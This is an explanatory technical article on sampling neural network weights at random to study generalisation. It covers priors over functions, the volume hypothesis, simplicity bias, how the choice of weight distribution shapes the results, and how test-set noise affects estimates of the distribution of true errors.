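# Sampling neural network weights at random to estimate the distribution of true errors

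## What sampling random weights is meant to estimate

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Normally a training algorithm sets them by running the network on labelled examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly until the outputs match the labels. In random weight sampling, a researcher skips training and draws every weight from a fixed probability distribution, scores the resulting network on some task, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The scores show how performance is distributed across the functions the network could compute.

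Sampling weights at random is a way to study why trained networks often do well on data they were not trained on, which standard theory does not explain. Researchers can use it to investigate how much of that success comes from the network's design and how much from the training algorithm. They don't use it to find a working network, since most of the sampled networks perform very poorly.

### Classifiers and their errors

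A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, the inputs are pictures and the labels are ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two errors. The training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The true error, which the paper calls the true risk, is the probability that the classifier gets a new input wrong when that input comes from the same distribution as the training data.

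Researchers can compute a classifier's training error, but they can't compute its true error exactly because nobody knows the distribution that real photographs come from. They estimate the true error by holding back some labelled examples as a test set and counting the classifier's mistakes on those. With 5,000 test examples, a classifier whose true error is 5% will typically have a test error within about 0.3 percentage points of that.

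A classifier generalises well, in the everyday sense, when its true error is low. In the technical literature, the term more often means that true error is close to training error, so a classifier with equally high true and training error would also generalise well. The two senses coincide for networks with zero training error, called interpolating networks, and this section considers only those.

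### From weights to functions

A network's weights matter only through the function it computes with them. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the map from each setting of the weights to the resulting function the parameter-function map. Many settings lead to the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

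The weight distribution is a probability distribution on the weights, chosen before any data come in. The map from weights to functions turns it into a distribution on functions, called the prior over functions. The prior probability of a function f is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it.

This happens even in a network with two weights. Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, the output is 1 if wx + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, and w and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network can compute four functions: always 1, always 0, copy the input, and flip the input. The sign of b determines the output for input 0, and the sign of w + b determines it for input 1. These signs tend to agree because both depend on b. Comparing areas in the square of possible weights gives a probability of 3/8 for each constant function and 1/8 for each of the other two.

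Suppose next that the correct answer is always 1, both inputs are equally likely, and the training set holds a single example, input 0 with label 1.

| Function | True error | Share of all weights | Share of all functions | Share of weights that fit the example | Gradient descent, stopped at first fit | Gradient descent, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1 |
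| Flip the input | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Copy the input | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show results for gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that lowers a loss, a measure of misfit on the training data. Here the training input is 0, so w has no effect on the loss and keeps its random starting value, while b increases. If the algorithm takes tiny steps and stops as soon as the example fits, 5/8 of the starting points end at "always 1". If it continues with the usual logistic loss, b keeps increasing until it outweighs any w, and every run ends at "always 1".

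The table contains three distributions that people easily confuse. The first is uniform over weights, which is what random sampling from a bounded box produces. The resulting prior over functions need not be uniform.

Drawing weights at random makes some functions far more likely than others. If every function were equally likely, learning would be impossible. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions, about 3 followed by 38 zeros, and they checked that the network can express almost all of them. Suppose each function were equally likely and a learner knew the right answer for 64 of the inputs. The functions that agree with those answers would split evenly on each of the other 64 inputs, so picking one of these functions at random would predict the remaining answers no better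 than a coin flip. Ten billion draws from equally likely functions would also almost certainly never repeat one. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten billion sets of random weights and found that functions recurred often enough to be ranked by frequency. The frequent ones tended to have short descriptions, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

The third distribution is that of trained networks. Training usually starts from a random draw too, which adds to the confusion, but the algorithm then moves the weights, and where they end depends on the step size, the stopping rule and much else. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write P_SGD(f|S) for the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the common variant that computes each step from a small batch of examples) ends at function f after training on the set S, and P_B(f|S) for the probability that random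 weights compute f, given that they fit S. Whether these two probabilities agree has to be tested empirically, and the toy network shows that they need not.

### Three error distributions

Replacing each function with its true error turns each of these distributions over networks into a distribution over errors. Three of them recur in the literature.

The errors of all random networks, before any training data is used, show how common good classifiers are for a given architecture and task. The useful information is in the lower tail, which shows how much of the weight distribution lies at 10% error, or at 1%. The mean error is nearly useless. In a two-class problem with weights drawn symmetrically around zero, reversing the signs of the final layer's weights reverses every answer, so each network with 10% error has an equally probable counterpart with 90% error, and the mean is one half whatever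 the task.

The second distribution covers only the random networks that fit the training set, each of which is a conditioned sample. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, define it as a ratio. For an error level ε,

R(ε) = P(fits the training set and has true error at most ε) / P(fits the training set).

Sampling random weights is meant to estimate the distribution of true errors a learner would get if it had to fit the training data but otherwise chose at random. A procedure called Guess and Check does this by drawing random weights until a network fits every training example, then keeping that network. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call a uniform draw among the interpolating weights the "dumbest possible" learning rule and say that nobody could run it at realistic scale. They study it because any generalisation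 it shows cannot come from a clever optimiser.

The third error distribution is that of trained networks, which are the ones practitioners use. Researchers estimate it by training a network many times from different starting weights and measuring the error each time.

Comparing all random networks with the random networks that fit the training data isolates the effect of the data. Comparing those that fit with the networks the optimiser finds isolates the effect of the optimiser. A result about one of these groups does not automatically hold for another. In the toy network, 5/8 of all random draws make mistakes, but 3/4 of the draws that fit the single training example make none. The fact that most random networks perform badly is therefore no objection to a claim about those that fit the training data.

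### Why the worst case says so little

Statistical learning theory approaches generalisation without using an error distribution. Its central tool is uniform convergence, a guarantee that with high probability over the draw of the training set, training error and true error are close for every classifier in the class at once. When the guarantee holds, training error is close to true error whichever classifier the learner picks. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this works when the class has limited capacity (roughly, its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels) and the training set is large enough for that capacity.

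Large networks have enough capacity to fit random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and then with random ones. With the true labels, a version of the Inception image network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images, without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. With random labels, the same architecture and training procedure again gave 100% accuracy in training but only 9.78% on the test, about the same as guessing among ten classes. A bound that depends only on the class of functions has to cover both outcomes, so it cannot guarantee anything better than the second.

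The same flexibility means that bad interpolating networks exist even when the labels are right. Training a network on the genuine training set plus extra inputs with deliberately wrong labels can produce one that interpolates the genuine data and fails elsewhere. Theisen and colleagues did something very similar with linear classifiers that separate handwritten zeros from ones. Given 350 training images, they constructed interpolating classifiers that got nearly every test image wrong. They also sampled 10,000 classifiers at random from those that fit the same number of images, and close to 100% of the sample had at least 95% test accuracy. A worst-case bound for this class of classifiers can reflect only the existence of the bad ones, not the high accuracy of typical ones.

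Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, and linear classifiers are not deep networks. On pictures of shirts and trousers, only about 60% of the sampled classifiers reached 95% accuracy, though nearly all reached 92%. Even so, the worst interpolating classifier may be extremely rare, and finding out whether it is requires estimating the distribution of true errors.

### Volume or gradient descent

If most interpolating networks generalise well, training may not need a special bias towards those that do. Chiang, Ni and colleagues put forward the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, presented at a 2023 machine-learning conference. It holds that solutions that generalise well occupy more of weight space, so an optimiser is likely to end up in one. They argue that the regularising effect others credit to gradient descent is generic, since optimisers that use no gradients show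 it too. On small training sets, they reported that such optimisers, including Guess and Check, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

"Volume" here means probability under the weight distribution, so with uniform weights in a box it is the fraction of the box they occupy. The volume hypothesis has more than one version. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) state that among weights with zero training error, those with low true error fill a large volume. This report uses that version. Others are referring to the size of individual low-loss regions. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) start from the observation that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume, which makes it a far bigger target for any optimiser. The two versions can lead to different conclusions, since many small regions can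 have more total volume than a few large ones.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also discuss how training relates to volume. The strongest hypothesis they describe is that training amounts to drawing weights at random, with probabilities weighted by the prior and by the fit to the data. They think this is probably false of real networks. They endorse a weaker version, in which training reaches each region of weights with the probability that such a draw would give it, but doesn't necessarily sample fairly within the region. In both versions, the optimiser lowers the training loss, and the architecture makes simple functions common among the weights where the loss is low.

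The rival view, which *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) calls the conventional wisdom, is that gradient descent and its variants are responsible for selecting among the weight settings that fit the training data. When many settings minimise the training loss, the algorithm's tendency to reach some rather than others is its implicit bias. Zhang and colleagues had already pointed to linear models, where the mechanism is easy to follow. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay within the span of those inputs, and the algorithm arrives at the fitting weights with the smallest norm. A random draw from the fitting weights can also have random components outside that span, so the two procedures select differently in linear models.

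It is less clear how far this extends to real networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer also ends near the smallest solution that fits the data, when the data are random and of high enough dimension. It also cites earlier work showing that no such rule holds in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues conceded that a bias in SGD does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

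Few people hold either view without qualification. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute the benefit of making networks wider to SGD, and the harm they saw from making them deeper to the architecture. Mingard and colleagues call the parameter-function map the primary explanation and attribute only second-order effects to the optimiser. Experiments have supported both views, apparently in part because they used training sets of very different sizes.

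Pakman and colleagues raise a different objection, which no experiment on volumes would settle. They accept that generalising solutions can occupy a large volume, but deny that this is a fundamental explanation. They write that volume, as a foundation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". It is tautological to say that "random interpolating networks usually generalise because most of the volume generalises", since both halves make the same claim. Volume is ill-defined as a foundation because whether a network generalises well depends on the correct rule as well as on the weights and training data. If the correct rule in the toy network were "flip the input" instead of "always 1", the training example, the fitting weights and the volumes of 3/4 and 1/4 would stay the same, but the networks in the larger volume would now make mistakes. Pakman and colleagues would start from simplicity bias,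 which is a property of the prior over functions and doesn't depend on the correct rule, and treat the large volume of generalising solutions as its consequence when the rule is simple.

This seems right as far as it goes. The volume hypothesis can still be tested on a given task, because the data there determine what counts as generalising. But simplicity bias leads to low error only if the correct rule is also simple, which is a further assumption. When Valle Pérez and colleagues gave their seven-input network more complex rules to learn, its error went up. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to every account of this kind. They argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to low true error, and that the word "simplicity" can hide the missing assumption. Theorems about prior probability do imply low true error when random weights have a high enough chance of fitting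 the training set, whether or not the functions are simple.

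## Choosing the distribution the weights are drawn from

The volumes for the two-weight network came from drawing both weights uniformly between −1 and 1. A different range or shape of distribution would have produced different volumes. Anyone who reports what "most random networks" do therefore has to say which distribution they drew the weights from, including the range if it was uniform.

Weights can be any real numbers, and no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers. Such a distribution would have to give the same probability to the interval from 0 to 1, the interval from 1 to 2, and so on without end. These probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise, but a distribution's probabilities must add up to 1. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) puts "uniform" in quotation marks for this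 reason. In each layer, it draws the weights either from a Gaussian (bell curve) or uniformly from a bounded box. Networks usually start training with weights drawn in one of these two ways.

Bounding the weights makes a uniform distribution possible, but which distribution is uniform depends on how the weights are parameterised. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) gives points in the plane as an analogy. If points are uniform by area over a disc, a quarter of them fall within half the radius of the centre, but half of them do if the angle and the distance from the centre are each uniform.

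The same thing happens with weights. A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes the same functions as one that multiplies it by a single weight w = uv. The absolute value of w is below 0.1 in 10% of draws if w is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but in 33% of draws if u and v are each drawn that way independently and then multiplied.

A fixed weight distribution can be converted to any other set of coordinates without changing the prior over functions. But the choice of which coordinates to make the distribution uniform in is arbitrary.

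### Boxes, spheres, bell curves and signs

A uniform distribution over a bounded box is the easiest choice to interpret, because the probability of any region is its share of the box's volume. Researchers often set the box's width using a recipe for initializing weights before training. Teney and colleagues use a standard one by Glorot and Bengio, which draws each weight uniformly between −s and s, with s = √(6/(inputs + outputs)) for the weight's layer. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs gets s ≈ 0.22. Teney and colleagues draw biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum, uniformly between −1 and 1.

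With independent Gaussian weights of equal spread σ, every direction in weight space is equally likely. The length of the weight vector hardly varies when there are many weights. With a million weights and σ = 0.05, nearly every draw has a length within about 0.1 of 50. Gaussian sampling is then almost the same as sampling uniformly from the surface of a sphere. Sampling uniformly from a box, by contrast, favours some directions over others because the box has corners. Scherlis and Belrose allow either a uniform or a Gaussian measure in their work on volume, and remark that the Gaussian measure has better practical properties but a slightly different interpretation. It gives the probability that a draw lands in a region, which depends on the region's location as well as its size.

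Restricting the weights to a finite set of values avoids the problem of infinity. Pakman and colleagues allow each weight to be only +1 or −1. The smallest of their networks has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible settings, all equally likely, and volume can be measured by counting settings. However, the restricted network may no longer be able to compute the same functions. No weight can be zero, which also rules out the simplest way to switch a neuron off.

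A uniform distribution over weights can produce an uneven distribution over functions, partly because some weights can be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues study weights drawn uniformly from a finite list of values that includes zero. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, the neuron has no effect on the output, and its incoming weights can take any allowed values. With ten inputs and allowed values of −1, 0 and 1, the incoming weights of one such idle neuron have 3^10 = 59,049 settings that all give the same function. A function that needs only two of twenty neurons can leave the other eighteen idle, so more weight settings produce it than produce a function that needs all twenty. Buzaglo and colleagues base their guarantees about true error on this bias toward simple functions.

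### Fourteen functions and their volumes

A single threshold unit with two inputs is small enough to work out exactly. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. Let w₁, w₂ and b each be uniform on [−1, 1], so that the weights fill a cube of volume 8.

The unit's answer for each input pair depends on whether a sum is above zero: b for (0,0), w₁ + b for (1,0), w₂ + b for (0,1), and w₁ + w₂ + b for (1,1). There are 16 ways to label the four pairs, but the unit can produce only 14 of them. It can't produce "exactly one input is on" or its opposite, because the sums for (1,0) and (0,1) add up to the same total as the sums for (0,0) and (1,1). The first two sums therefore can't both be above zero while the other two are both at or below it, or the reverse.

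The function "always 1" needs all four sums above zero. For a fixed b between 0 and 1, the conditions w₁ > −b and w₂ > −b leave a square of side 1 + b in the plane of w₁ and w₂. The condition w₁ + w₂ > −b then cuts a right-angled triangle with legs of length b from one corner, leaving an area of (1 + b)² − b²/2. Integrating this over b from 0 to 1 gives 7/3 − 1/6 = 13/6, which is 13/48 of the cube.

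AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, which requires b ≤ 0. With c = −b, the conditions are w₁ ≤ c, w₂ ≤ c and w₁ + w₂ > c. They enclose a right-angled triangle with legs of length c and area c²/2. Integrating this area over c from 0 to 1 gives a volume of 1/6, which is 1/48 of the cube.

Reversing every sign turns "always 1" into "always 0" and AND into its opposite, NAND, so the two functions in each pair have equal volumes. Similar calculations give 2/48 for each of the other ten functions. A uniform draw over functions would give each of the 14 a probability of 1/14, about 7.1%. The table compares this with the percentage for each single function under four ways of drawing the weights.

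| Function | How many | All three uniform on [−1, 1] | Range of b doubled | All three Gaussian, equal spread | Uniform on [−1, 1], inputs coded −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1, always 0 | 2 | 27.1% | 37.5% | 27.7% | 8.3% |
| AND, NAND | 2 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| OR, NOR | 2 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Copy or flip one input | 4 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| "x₁ but not x₂" and its relatives | 4 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 6.3% |

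Drawing the weights from a Gaussian instead of a cube barely changes the probability of the constant functions, but it makes AND about 30% less likely. Doubling the range of b raises the constant functions' share of draws from just over half to three quarters.

The last column shows that drawing weights uniformly is not neutral, because the result depends on how the inputs are coded. Writing "off" as −1 instead of 0 doesn't change which functions the unit can compute, since halving both weights and adding the two halves to b gives a new unit that agrees with the old one on every input. But a cube in the new weights corresponds to a slanted block in the old ones, so sampling uniformly from a cube gives a different distribution over functions. Under the new coding, the constants are no more common than the functions that copy an input, and the distribution is close to uniform over the 14 functions.

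Weights of ±1 give yet another distribution. There are only eight settings, which produce only six functions. The probability of AND rises to 1/8, and no setting copies an input. "Always 0" has probability 3/8 but "always 1" only 1/8, because a sum can now be exactly zero, and the rule outputs 0 when that happens.

### Weight scale and biases

Many deep networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network still computes the same function. Each function can therefore be computed with arbitrarily large weights. If the weights are unbounded, the volumes being compared are typically infinite, so comparing them is meaningful only after the weights are restricted to a box or weighted by a bell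 curve.

The result then depends on where the range of weights is cut off. Take one ReLU neuron without a bias, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight u. For positive inputs and positive w, its output is the input times the slope uw. If both weights are uniform on [−1, 1], slopes near 0.1 are 3.3 times as common as slopes near 0.5. If both are uniform on [−10, 10], they are only 1.3 times as common. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention a related warning from earlier work, which rescaled weights to turn flat minima of the training loss into sharp ones without changing the function.

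A two-class classifier uses only the sign of the output, so some differences between weight distributions don't affect its labels. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor changes no label. If the network has biases, scaling the weights alone can change labels. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies the signal from the input by eight and the contribution of the first layer's biases by four, but leaves the last bias unchanged. Increasing the weights therefore has the same kind of effect on the labels as reducing the biases.

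In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove that part of the prior is the same for many weight distributions. They consider one threshold unit without a bias and count how many of the 2^n possible inputs it labels 1. Every count from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely, for any weight distribution that stays the same when the sign of any weight is reversed. The case n = 2 illustrates the proof. Suppose w₁ is larger in size than w₂. The four patterns of signs are equally likely, and they produce counts of 3 (both positive), 2 (only w₁ positive), 1 (only w₂ positive) and 0 (both negative). The sizes of the weights affect which inputs are labelled 1, but not how likely each count is.

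This already makes the prior uneven. Each possible count of inputs labelled 1 has the same total probability, which is shared among the functions with that count. With seven inputs, only one function labels no input 1, while a great many label about half the inputs 1. Functions that give most inputs the same label therefore tend to be individually more probable, whether the weights are drawn from a Gaussian or a centred box.

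The shape of the weight distribution affects which functions are likely, even among those that output 1 equally often. With seven inputs and 100 million samples, Mingard, Skalse and their co-authors found less simplicity bias among such functions for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones, although the overall ranking curves were nearly indistinguishable. Adding bias terms drawn from a wide distribution pushed the probability of each constant function towards one half. Adding ReLU layers made functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s more common, and the two constant functions dominated in very deep networks.

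Teney and colleagues list the size of the biases as having no effect on complexity. This apparent contradiction probably comes mostly from a difference in measures. They measured how fast a network's raw output varies across its inputs, with no threshold applied, and their frequency measure leaves out the constant part of the output. A large final bias shifts the output up or down without making it vary faster, but the shift can put every input on the same side of a threshold. So a distribution that is harmless for one estimate can determine the result of another.

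### Simplicity bias in deeper networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled the weights of a seven-input network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. They used Gaussians and uniform distributions over boxes, with several spreads, and the curve of frequency against rank hardly changed. In each case the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln N), where N = 2^128 is the number of possible functions. This formula gives the most common function about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth most common about 0.011%.

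The complexity measure, based on Lempel-Ziv compression, takes a function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and gives low scores to strings with repeating patterns. Each function's probability stayed below 2^(−aK + b), where K is its complexity score and a and b are constants for the network.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't reveal a function much rarer than one in ten billion, which is only about eight orders of magnitude below the most common one. The extrapolation is reasonable, since the formula fits well over the sampled range and has no adjustable parameters, but nobody has sampled the rest of the curve. As the paper acknowledges, the theory behind the ceiling shows that if a map from weights to functions is biased, the bias will favour simple outputs,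 but it doesn't show that the map is biased. They did find the same pattern in something closer to a working network, a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where more probable labellings were again simpler.

So for ReLU networks of this kind, the choice between a uniform and a Gaussian distribution seems to matter little. Teney and colleagues report similar findings for Gaussian, uniform-ball and long-tailed weights, but they deny that simplicity bias is a general property of neural networks. They sampled random weights for many architectures, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the output by its frequencies, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by its compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

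With ReLU activations, almost all the random networks computed simple functions at any depth or weight size. With tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1), sine and Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. Two common components removed much of this sensitivity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, made weight size irrelevant for every activation. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity close to the lowest levels at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity even with ReLU. The number of neurons per layer made no difference.

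They also built a network with no such preference. Its adjustable weights are the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves, so random weights spread the output evenly over all frequencies, and the functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they call it practically useless. They report that they could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' success with random networks that fit the training data when they used a different loss function, but not when they used this architecture. This is good evidence that the results of random sampling depend on how weights map to functions, and that fitting the training data isn't enough for a random network to succeed.

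These experiments mostly used small networks with two inputs, because their outputs can be drawn as pictures. Teney and colleagues also tested a larger network, the language model GPT-2. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies, drawing new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's usual activation with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh made them more complex, as in the small networks.

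The stability of ReLU networks is inconvenient because researchers who can't change the simplicity bias can't show that it, rather than some other property of the network, makes the network generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier work, including that of Valle Pérez and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2025 paper. It avoids the problem by using tanh instead of ReLU. When the weights are small, tanh is nearly a straight line, and differences between inputs stay small as they pass through the layers. When the weights are large, each neuron behaves almost like a switch, and a slight difference between two inputs can grow from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and σ_w, the spread of the Gaussian that the weights are drawn from, controls how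 far into it a network goes.

They used seven yes-or-no inputs again, with ten layers of 40 tanh neurons, and drew 100 million sets of weights at values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior looked like that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 the simplicity bias was weaker, but they estimate that even then the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

That was not enough, because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Random networks came close to this at σ_w = 1. If the probability of each function falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), so a level of complexity 100 bits higher is about a thousand times as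 likely. At σ_w = 8, random networks mostly computed complex functions.

Generalisation got worse as a result. Both kinds of network were trained until they made no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested on the other 64. The σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors on simple rules, and both kinds did badly on very complex rules. In larger networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, error also rose as σ_w and the number of layers increased.

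This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since the architecture and the data stayed the same while the weight distribution changed. It isn't conclusive, because σ_w set the starting point of training as well as the prior, and chaotic networks may be harder to train well for other reasons. Some tasks also need complex functions rather than simple ones. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on sums in modular arithmetic, where the label flips rapidly as the sum increases. On the versions with faster flips, the networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations, tuned towards higher complexity, learned every version.

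### Repeating the estimate under a second distribution

The right weight distribution depends on the purpose. There is good reason to use the initialization distribution when explaining trained networks, although trained weights can end up on a very different scale. Estimating a geometric volume requires sampling uniformly from a box and justifying its width. In either case, an easy check is to draw the weights from a second reasonable distribution, keeping the architecture, data and scoring fixed, and report how much the estimate changes.

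For rare functions, the change in probability should be reported as a ratio, since a difference of half a percentage point can hide a large change. With the threshold unit, AND takes 48 draws on average to appear when all three parameters are uniform on [−1, 1], 68 when they are Gaussian, and 16 when the inputs are coded as −1 and 1. The change also has to exceed the sampling noise. In 10,000 draws, AND would appear about 208 times under the uniform distribution and 146 times under the Gaussian, typically varying by 12 to 14 either way. That many draws would be enough to tell the two distributions apart, but a few hundred would not.

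A second distribution should differ from the first in the scale of the weights and in how it treats the biases, because changing only the shape is too weak a test. Shrinking the range of b to a tenth of its original width raises the number of draws needed to produce AND from 48 to 4,800. If b is set to zero, as many training recipes do at the start, AND never appears. The tanh networks also behaved differently when their weights were larger, even though the distribution was still Gaussian.

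Contrary to Chiang and colleagues, Peleg and Hein found that random networks which fit a small training set did worse on new data than trained ones. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein argue that the way the weights were initialised and the loss was normalised can explain Chiang and colleagues' result.

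## Estimating the distribution of true errors from sampled networks

To estimate the distribution of true errors, a researcher draws K networks independently from the chosen weight distribution, measures each network's error rate on N held-out examples, and plots the K error rates in a histogram. The fraction of networks in each bin estimates the probability that a network drawn from the weight distribution has a true error in that range.

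Martinetz and Martinetz (2022), in *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?*, estimated the distribution of true errors by sampling a million networks per architecture. The task was to separate two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, where the best possible classifier is wrong 2.28% of the time. They drew the weights uniformly from a sphere, which didn't exclude any classifiers because the networks had no biases. They tested each network on 10,000 points, half from each cloud, and sorted the error rates into 100 bins. For networks with one hidden layer, the histogram had a single peak at an error of 0.5, and good classifiers were rare. Increasing the number of hidden neurons from 10 to 100, which raised the number of weights from 120 to 1,200, hardly changed the histogram's shape.

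Before deep learning, Scheffer's *Error Estimation and Model Selection* (1999) estimated the distribution of error rates by drawing classification rules at random. The aim was to predict, without running a learning algorithm, how well it would do.

A histogram of the sampled networks' test errors only approximates the distribution of true errors. Each test error is inexact because it is measured on a finite number of examples, N, and the histogram misses rare networks because only a finite number, K, are drawn. Increasing one of these numbers does not make up for the other being too small.

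### The exact histogram for a threshold unit

The threshold unit with two inputs is small enough that its error distribution can be worked out exactly. Let w₁, w₂ and b be uniform on [−1, 1] as before, let AND be the correct rule, and let the four input pairs be equally likely. A unit's true error is then the fraction of pairs on which it disagrees with AND. "Always 0" is wrong only on (1,1), so its error is 1/4. OR is wrong on (1,0) and (0,1), so its error is 1/2. Computing the error of all 14 functions and adding up the volumes of those with the same error gives the distribution.

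| True error | Functions, with volumes in forty-eighths | Total volume | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AND (1) | 1/48 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Always 0 (13), copy x₁ (2), copy x₂ (2) | 17/48 | 3 |
| 1/2 | OR (2), NOR (2), "x₁ but not x₂" and its three relatives (2 each) | 12/48 | 6 |
| 3/4 | Always 1 (13), flip x₁ (2), flip x₂ (2) | 17/48 | 3 |
| 1 | NAND (1) | 1/48 | 1 |

A uniform draw over functions would give probabilities of 1/14, 3/14, 6/14, 3/14 and 1/14, with a single peak in the middle. Random weights give two peaks, at 1/4 and 3/4, mainly because the two constant functions take up more than half the volume.

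### Noise from the test set

A network with true error E makes a binomially distributed number of mistakes on N independent test examples. The fraction it gets wrong equals E on average, with a standard error of √(E(1 − E)/N). With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.005 at an error of 0.5, 0.003 at 0.1 and 0.001 at 0.01. Martinetz and Martinetz had 1,800 test images when they moved on to handwritten ones and twos, so the standard error at 0.5 was about 0.012, which is more than the 0.01 width of a bin in a 100-bin histogram.

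The noise widens the histogram. If every network had its own test set, the variance of the scores would be the variance of the true errors plus the average of E(1 − E)/N. Martinetz and Martinetz mention an extreme case, a two-class problem whose labels are coin flips. Every network then has a true error of exactly 0.5, so the true distribution is a single spike. Scores on 10,000 examples would still have a standard deviation of 0.005, and about 30 in a million networks would score below 0.48 by chance.

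Luck distorts the estimate most in the lower tail, where lucky networks can outnumber good ones. Scheffer points out that some rules will make no mistakes on a small sample even if none has a true error of zero. With 20 test examples each, a million coin-flipping networks would produce about one perfect score. This bias shrinks as the test set grows. Anyone who picks the best networks from a sample should score them again on fresh examples, because their first scores are too good on average.

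Synthetic data sometimes makes a test set unnecessary. Theisen and colleagues use a formula to calculate the true error of each linear classifier on data drawn from two Gaussian distributions.

### One test set for every network

A separate test set for each of a million networks would take ten billion labelled examples at N = 10,000. Researchers therefore usually score all the networks on the same examples, which makes the scores dependent. For two fixed networks f and g, the covariance of their scores over random test sets is

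(P(both wrong on the same input) − E(f)E(g)) / N.

It is positive if the two tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to be right where the other is wrong. Two networks that compute the same function always get the same score.

For the threshold unit, suppose the test set consists of 100 random input pairs and happens to contain (1,1) 29 times instead of the expected 25. Every unit that computes "always 0" then has a test error of 0.29, and every unit that computes "always 1" has a test error of 0.71. Sampling a million more units gives a better estimate of the heights of these two histogram bars but doesn't correct their positions.

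Theisen and colleagues define two distributions, one for errors on a given test set and one for true errors. More draws bring the histogram closer to the test-set distribution. Narrow bins can hide the difference between the two by making the location of a peak look like a more precise estimate of true accuracy than it is. Pakman and colleagues group test scores into bins of ten correct answers out of 10,000, but at 80% accuracy the binomial standard error is 40 answers, or four bins.

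The uncertainty from a shared test set is easy to estimate if the researcher has stored which examples each network got wrong. The researcher can draw N examples from the test set with replacement, rebuild the whole histogram from them, and repeat this a few hundred times to see how much the bar heights vary.

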